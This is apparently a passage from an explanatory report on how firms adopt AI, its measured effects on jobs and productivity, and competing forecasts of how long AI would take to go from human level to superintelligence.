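Other sources give much higher figures. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses Ramp's data, in which more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026. Ramp's customers use digital financial tools more than most firms do, so they are not typical. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69 per cent of firms used AI in some form, based on a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January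 2026. A firm where one manager drafts letters with a chatbot may count as a user in any of these surveys.

Firms differ far more in how much they use AI than in whether they use it. In October 2026 the median business in Ramp's sample spent 16 dollars per employee on AI, while the median among the top 1 per cent spent about 10,200 dollars, more than 600 times as much. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 per cent of AI-using firms in the Census data use it in three functions or fewer.

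### Jobs and productivity

@IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese account of the four-country survey, reports that more than 90 per cent of firms saw no effect from AI on employment between 2023 and 2025, and 89 per cent saw none on productivity. On average, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the following three years. Those changes are small, but 60 per cent of firms expected no productivity gain, so a minority expected considerably more than the average.

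The strongest evidence of an effect on jobs concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, uses payroll records to compare workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI. In its August 2026 update, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19 per cent below that of their peers. This is a gap between two groups, not the share of workers who lost their jobs. Imas and colleagues cite this and other studies in which junior employment fell by 7.7 to 19 per cent, mainly because firms hired fewer people, while senior employment and pay held steady or rose. Starting wages fell by 4.2 per cent.

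These findings fit one part of the model by Imas and his co-authors, because junior staff do the work that AI can most easily match, while senior staff coordinate others. The findings fit Imas's wage prediction less well, because junior employment has fallen more than junior pay.

Critics doubt that AI caused the decline. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* describes a study by several American universities that found job prospects for programmers and writers began to worsen in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Interest rates also rose that year, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The Yale Budget Lab found no change in the labour market that it could attribute to AI. A Federal Reserve study estimated that the United States had about 500,000 fewer programming jobs than expected three years after ChatGPT's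 release, though the researchers warned against reading this as a count of lost jobs. Some of that gap probably has other causes, since the decline began before ChatGPT, but AI could still have contributed later.

Software development also shows how unfinished tasks hold back output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. In the task example, making coding 2.8 times as fast raises total output by 30 per cent if coding takes up about 36 per cent of the work. That share is close to Narayanan's rough estimate that writing code is a third of a software engineer's job. The match may be partly luck, since more coding activity is not the same as faster coding. The lack of a corresponding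 rise in downloads suggests that users' limited time to try new programs is a further constraint.

### Which industries have moved first

Programming adopted AI first, by a wide margin. Engineering departments accounted for 72 per cent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a purpose in October 2026, though their payments had fallen from a summer peak. Customer support came next, and its share rose from 0.8 per cent in June to 13.3 per cent in October. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 50 to 60 per cent of very large firms in information, professional services and finance use AI. Freelancers were also affected early. Imas and colleagues cite studies in which jobs and earnings on online freelance platforms fell after generative AI arrived, and note that coordination matters least in such work.

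Health care is a cautious sector, but Kent Applied reports that 27.6 per cent of health care and social assistance businesses used AI by early October, slightly more than the national average. However, the survey includes AI use in any business function, so a clinic that uses AI only to write appointment reminders counts as a user.

AI companies' revenue has grown far faster than the number of firms that use AI. Mint put the industry's revenue at about $50 billion a year around the end of 2025. By August 2026, OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent income scaled up to a full year) exceeded $40 billion, according to The Business Times. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. But Mint cites a JPMorgan Chase estimate that the industry will need about $650 billion a year to justify its planned investment up to 2030.

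This growth comes from a small group of heavy users. About 1 per cent of the businesses in Ramp's sample provide 80 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from Ramp customers. Many of these heavy users are technology companies, financial firms and start-ups. Rising revenue is therefore much better evidence of intensive AI use in a few industries than of AI use across the whole economy.

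The share of firms using AI is rising gradually, with at least one pause. Spending looks more like the start of a series of waves, with programming first and customer support second, although the evidence for the second wave is only four months of growth. Employment and productivity across the whole economy have changed little.

These figures are consistent with any of the competing views. In the task example, an economy that has automated a fifth of its labour produces only a quarter more per worker, whether the remaining labour is automated within two years or forty. Acemoglu, whose estimate of the gains from AI is among the lowest, was one of more than 200 economists and AI researchers who warned in July 2026 that AI could bring a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution" in far less time.

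Better measurements could distinguish the views earlier. Imas and colleagues want benchmarks that show how output changes as identical copies of an AI are added, with computing power per copy held constant. They also want data on the ratio of each firm's AI spending to its wages. A steep rise in that ratio in one industry after another would suggest a series of transformations, while a steep rise in most industries within the same year or two would look more like a single break. If adoption kept spreading while the ratio stayed low in most firms, AI would be following the path of electricity before 1920.

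## Forecasts of the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence

Estimates of how long AI would take to get from human level to superintelligence range from a few months to more than fifty years. They differ partly because forecasters choose different events to mark the start and end of the interval.

Suppose AI takes over all programming at a leading laboratory in January 2028, outperforms top experts in every field in January 2030, and becomes superintelligent in January 2031, but does not do half of the world's office work until 2038. A forecaster would get three years counting from the takeover of programming to superintelligence, one year from expert level to superintelligence, and eight years from expert level to half of all office work.

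### Davidson's model and AI 2027

Tom Davidson's 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measured the time from AI that could automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson used the human brain as a guide to how much effective compute full automation would need, then estimated how much less would be enough for the first 20 per cent. If the gap were 10,000-fold and effective compute grew tenfold a year, crossing it would take four years. His model predicts a shorter time because AI does more and more of the research.

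Davidson's median forecast was about three years, with a one in four chance of less than one year. The interval he forecast ends roughly when AGI arrives. He thought superintelligence would probably follow within another year, but AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that he did not claim his model described that later period well. The same is true of GATE, a successor model by Epoch AI.

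The best-known of the later forecasts is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explains in *Introducing AI 2027* that AI in the scenario passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, an interval of well under a year. The technology news site DIGIT describes the scenario's superintelligence as a system vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

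The calculation behind the scenario started from a "superhuman coder". AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) defines this as a system that can do any coding task the leading company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The forecasters listed the milestones between that system and superintelligence, then estimated how long human researchers alone would need to reach each one and how much AI would speed them up. A step that would take people four years, for example, takes six months at eight times the speed. In their median case, each doubling of the speed-up took about 70 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took four months, all the later ones together would take just over nine months.

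### The later model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this calculation with a three-stage model. The first stage ends with an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire programming staff. To estimate when that will happen, the forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizons to a length they guess is sufficient, adjusting for slower growth in computing power and for AI's own help with research. Nobody knows what length is sufficient, so Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) added two other guides: how much AI speeds up software engineers, and AI companies' revenue.

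The next stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which makes all human researchers at the company unnecessary. This AI needs "research taste", the forecasters' term for skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. They estimate how fast this skill will grow by looking at how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other measures.

In the last stage, AI improves itself until it becomes an ASI, which exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional. If the median professional scores 50 on some scale and the best human scores 80, an ASI scores 140. This is a much lower threshold than outperforming 20,000 coordinated experts, so AI would reach it sooner at the same rate of progress.

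The pace of the last stage depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. If only taste improves, each doubling of research speed takes 20 per cent longer than the last in the median case under the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators. The doublings get faster in 38 per cent of his simulations.

The model's probability of getting from automated coder to ASI was 26 per cent within a year and 43 per cent within three. Lifland raised these to 30 and 60 per cent, mainly because the model leaves out automated chip research and production. His median is therefore between one and three years, while the model's is above three. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), a Japanese commentary, gives the model's typical dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for ASI, a little over three years apart.

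The forecasts changed sharply after METR's November 2026 report that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. Depending on the forecaster, they give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They think both milestones could easily fall within the same year.

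In one method, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched METR's result, which they read as showing that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even with the most aggressive settings, their August model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of that by November, so the filter would keep fewer than 40 of every 1,000 simulations. If the model failed because something is missing from it, those few may be a poor guide to what comes next. The team looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion.

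### Surveys and forecasting sites

Metaculus, a site where volunteers post forecasts, has two questions about the time from "weak" AGI to superintelligence. Weak AGI here means a system that passes a fixed set of tests but may still perform worse than people on other tasks. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) covers the time until the first superintelligent AI. Its median forecast fell from 42 months in November 2024 to 30 months by July 2025. *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020) covers the time until a superintelligent "oracle", a machine that answers questions. Its median forecast was 19 months in February 2025 and 22 months that October.

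Forecasts varied widely around the medians, from a sharp break to slow change. In July 2025, a quarter of the forecasts of the interval to superintelligent AI were below about eight months, a quarter were above ten years, and 12 per cent were above fifty years.

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It measures the interval from high-level machine intelligence, which exists when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. This is far above the level of the median person, so the interval excludes some of the progress that other forecasters count. Even from that starting point, the median respondent in 2016 gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years, and a 50 per cent chance within thirty years. In 2022 the thirty-year figure was 60 per cent.

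The same survey presented an argument that if AI did most research, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in under five years. In 2022 the median respondent thought this argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct. The questions barely changed in the next edition, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

AI Impacts published the newest edition of its survey in September 2026, with answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's Hungarian report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 1,580 respondents gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, and the same chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2098. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job, so the two dates should be close together. The 56-year gap suggests that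 many respondents have no settled view, and their answers about the period after human-level AI are probably no firmer. Only 10 per cent of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented.

Survey results are also easy to misread. *Introducing LEAP*, on an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes a correction to one result. The average expert expected 23 per cent of the panel to say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best described AI. This figure is an expected share of the panel, not the probability of rapid progress. If every expert were certain that exactly 23 per cent of the panel would choose that scenario, the implied chance of a majority choosing it would be zero.

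The table gives the forecasts with their start and end points. For Metaculus, the brackets contain the middle half of the forecasts.

| Source | Date | From | To | Median or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 2016 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Vastly better at every task | 10% within 2 years, 50% within 30 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2022 | The same | Vastly better at every profession | 60% within 30 years |
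| Davidson | 2023 | Could automate 20% of cognitive tasks | Could automate all of them | About 3 years |
| casens, on Metaculus | November 2024 | Weak AGI | Superintelligent AI | 42 months (12–142) |
| Metaculus | February 2025 | Weak AGI | Superintelligent oracle | 19 months (5–98) |
| *Introducing AI 2027* | April 2025 | Human level | Superintelligence | Under a year |
| Metaculus | July 2025 | Weak AGI | Superintelligent AI | 30 months (8–120) |
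| Metaculus | October 2025 | Weak AGI | Superintelligent oracle | 22 months (5–159) |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland's view | December 2025 | Automated coder | ASI | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 |

### Why forecasters disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the returns to research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found that software alone caused an explosion in 49 per cent of his simulations. For an explosion, AI has to become able to do more research tasks and also do each task with less computing power, and progress on one cannot make up for a lack of the other. Tadepalli estimates that abilities are probably growing fast enough, while efficiency is on the borderline. Uncertainty about efficiency accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about an explosion, so people can reach opposite conclusions from slightly different values for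 one quantity that nobody has measured well.

Forecasters also disagree about how much AI progress depends on experiments. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli argues that Anthropic may have sped up partly because it had more computing power for experiments. If so, the raw figures overstate AI's contribution, and progress could slow when the supply of chips does. Lifland expects laboratories with abundant AI labour to turn to research that needs fewer experiments, which would make the supply of chips less of a limit.

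Writers also disagree about how quickly a superhuman AI researcher would lead to AI that outperforms experts in every field. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz expects this step to be quick because the researcher can build its own successors, though he puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only AI research. Faster work by Anthropic's programmers is not evidence against the view that AI lacks the data to master medicine or management.

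*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) quantifies this dispute with a variant of the AI Futures model that separates two kinds of judgement. The first is predicting which small experiments will still work at full scale, which developers can check. The second is knowing whether a better test score means a more useful model, which is much harder to check. In the model, AI outdoes top experts in June 2027 if both kinds improve equally fast, but 20 months later, in February 2029, if the second improves at a sixth of the rate of the first.

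Forecasts differ most when the end point is an effect on the world. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander estimates the time between AI being able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 25 per cent chance that this takes less than three years and a 50 per cent chance that it takes less than ten. He notes that personal computers took about twenty years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in them. Alexander expects capability to rise very fast but allows that work may change much more slowly, so he partly agrees with both sides of the debate about AI as a normal technology.

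The AI Futures Project expects larger economic effects. In its newer scenario, *AI 2040*, governments agree to delay superintelligence, but the economy still grows by 50 per cent in 2032 and then doubles every year on average until 2037, with employment falling to 12 per cent. The newsletter *FP! Week In Review #41* accepts that superintelligence may come soon but calls such growth absurd, partly because the public would resist it, and cites Rhode Island's recent regulation of self-checkouts to protect jobs.

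### How earlier forecasts have done

Nobody can yet check a forecast of the interval, because AI has not clearly reached most of the starting points. Earlier forecasts of the speed of progress can be checked, and many were too slow. Davidson's model originally gave 2040 for AGI. With newer data on computing power and algorithms, which both improved faster than he expected, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Researchers in the AI Impacts surveys have moved their date for high-level machine intelligence from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the newest one. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), they gave at least an even chance that AI would build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. Agents that complete week-long software tasks can very probably do that already.

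Some forecasts have instead predicted faster progress than occurred. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010. AI 2027 was also too fast at first. Its authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that the quantities they could measure had advanced at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, though most of the events they described were on schedule. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months.

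They also found that the calculation wrongly assumed that software research never gets harder and, because of an error, exaggerated how much AI would help before it could automate coding. Correcting these and other assumptions moved the median date for a superhuman coder three to five years later. The revised model then underestimated the pace of progress. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecast dates for an automated coder more than a year earlier because coding agents had improved faster than expected. By November, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the original scenario.

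Other close observers made the same error in 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. But the estimate that exceeded these forecasts is hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then removed the most important evidence from the published report to protect its secrets.

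AI 2027 overestimates AI's ability to do ordinary work, and by a growing margin, on the real OpenAI tasks that Naam examined. This differs sharply from the earlier assessment, but both could be right, since AI may speed up research at one company while still failing at long and messy assignments.

Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 within three months, largely because of one report. That shift of about three years is longer than many of the intervals in the table, so the forecasting record does not support predictions precise enough to put superintelligence one year after human-level AI rather than three.
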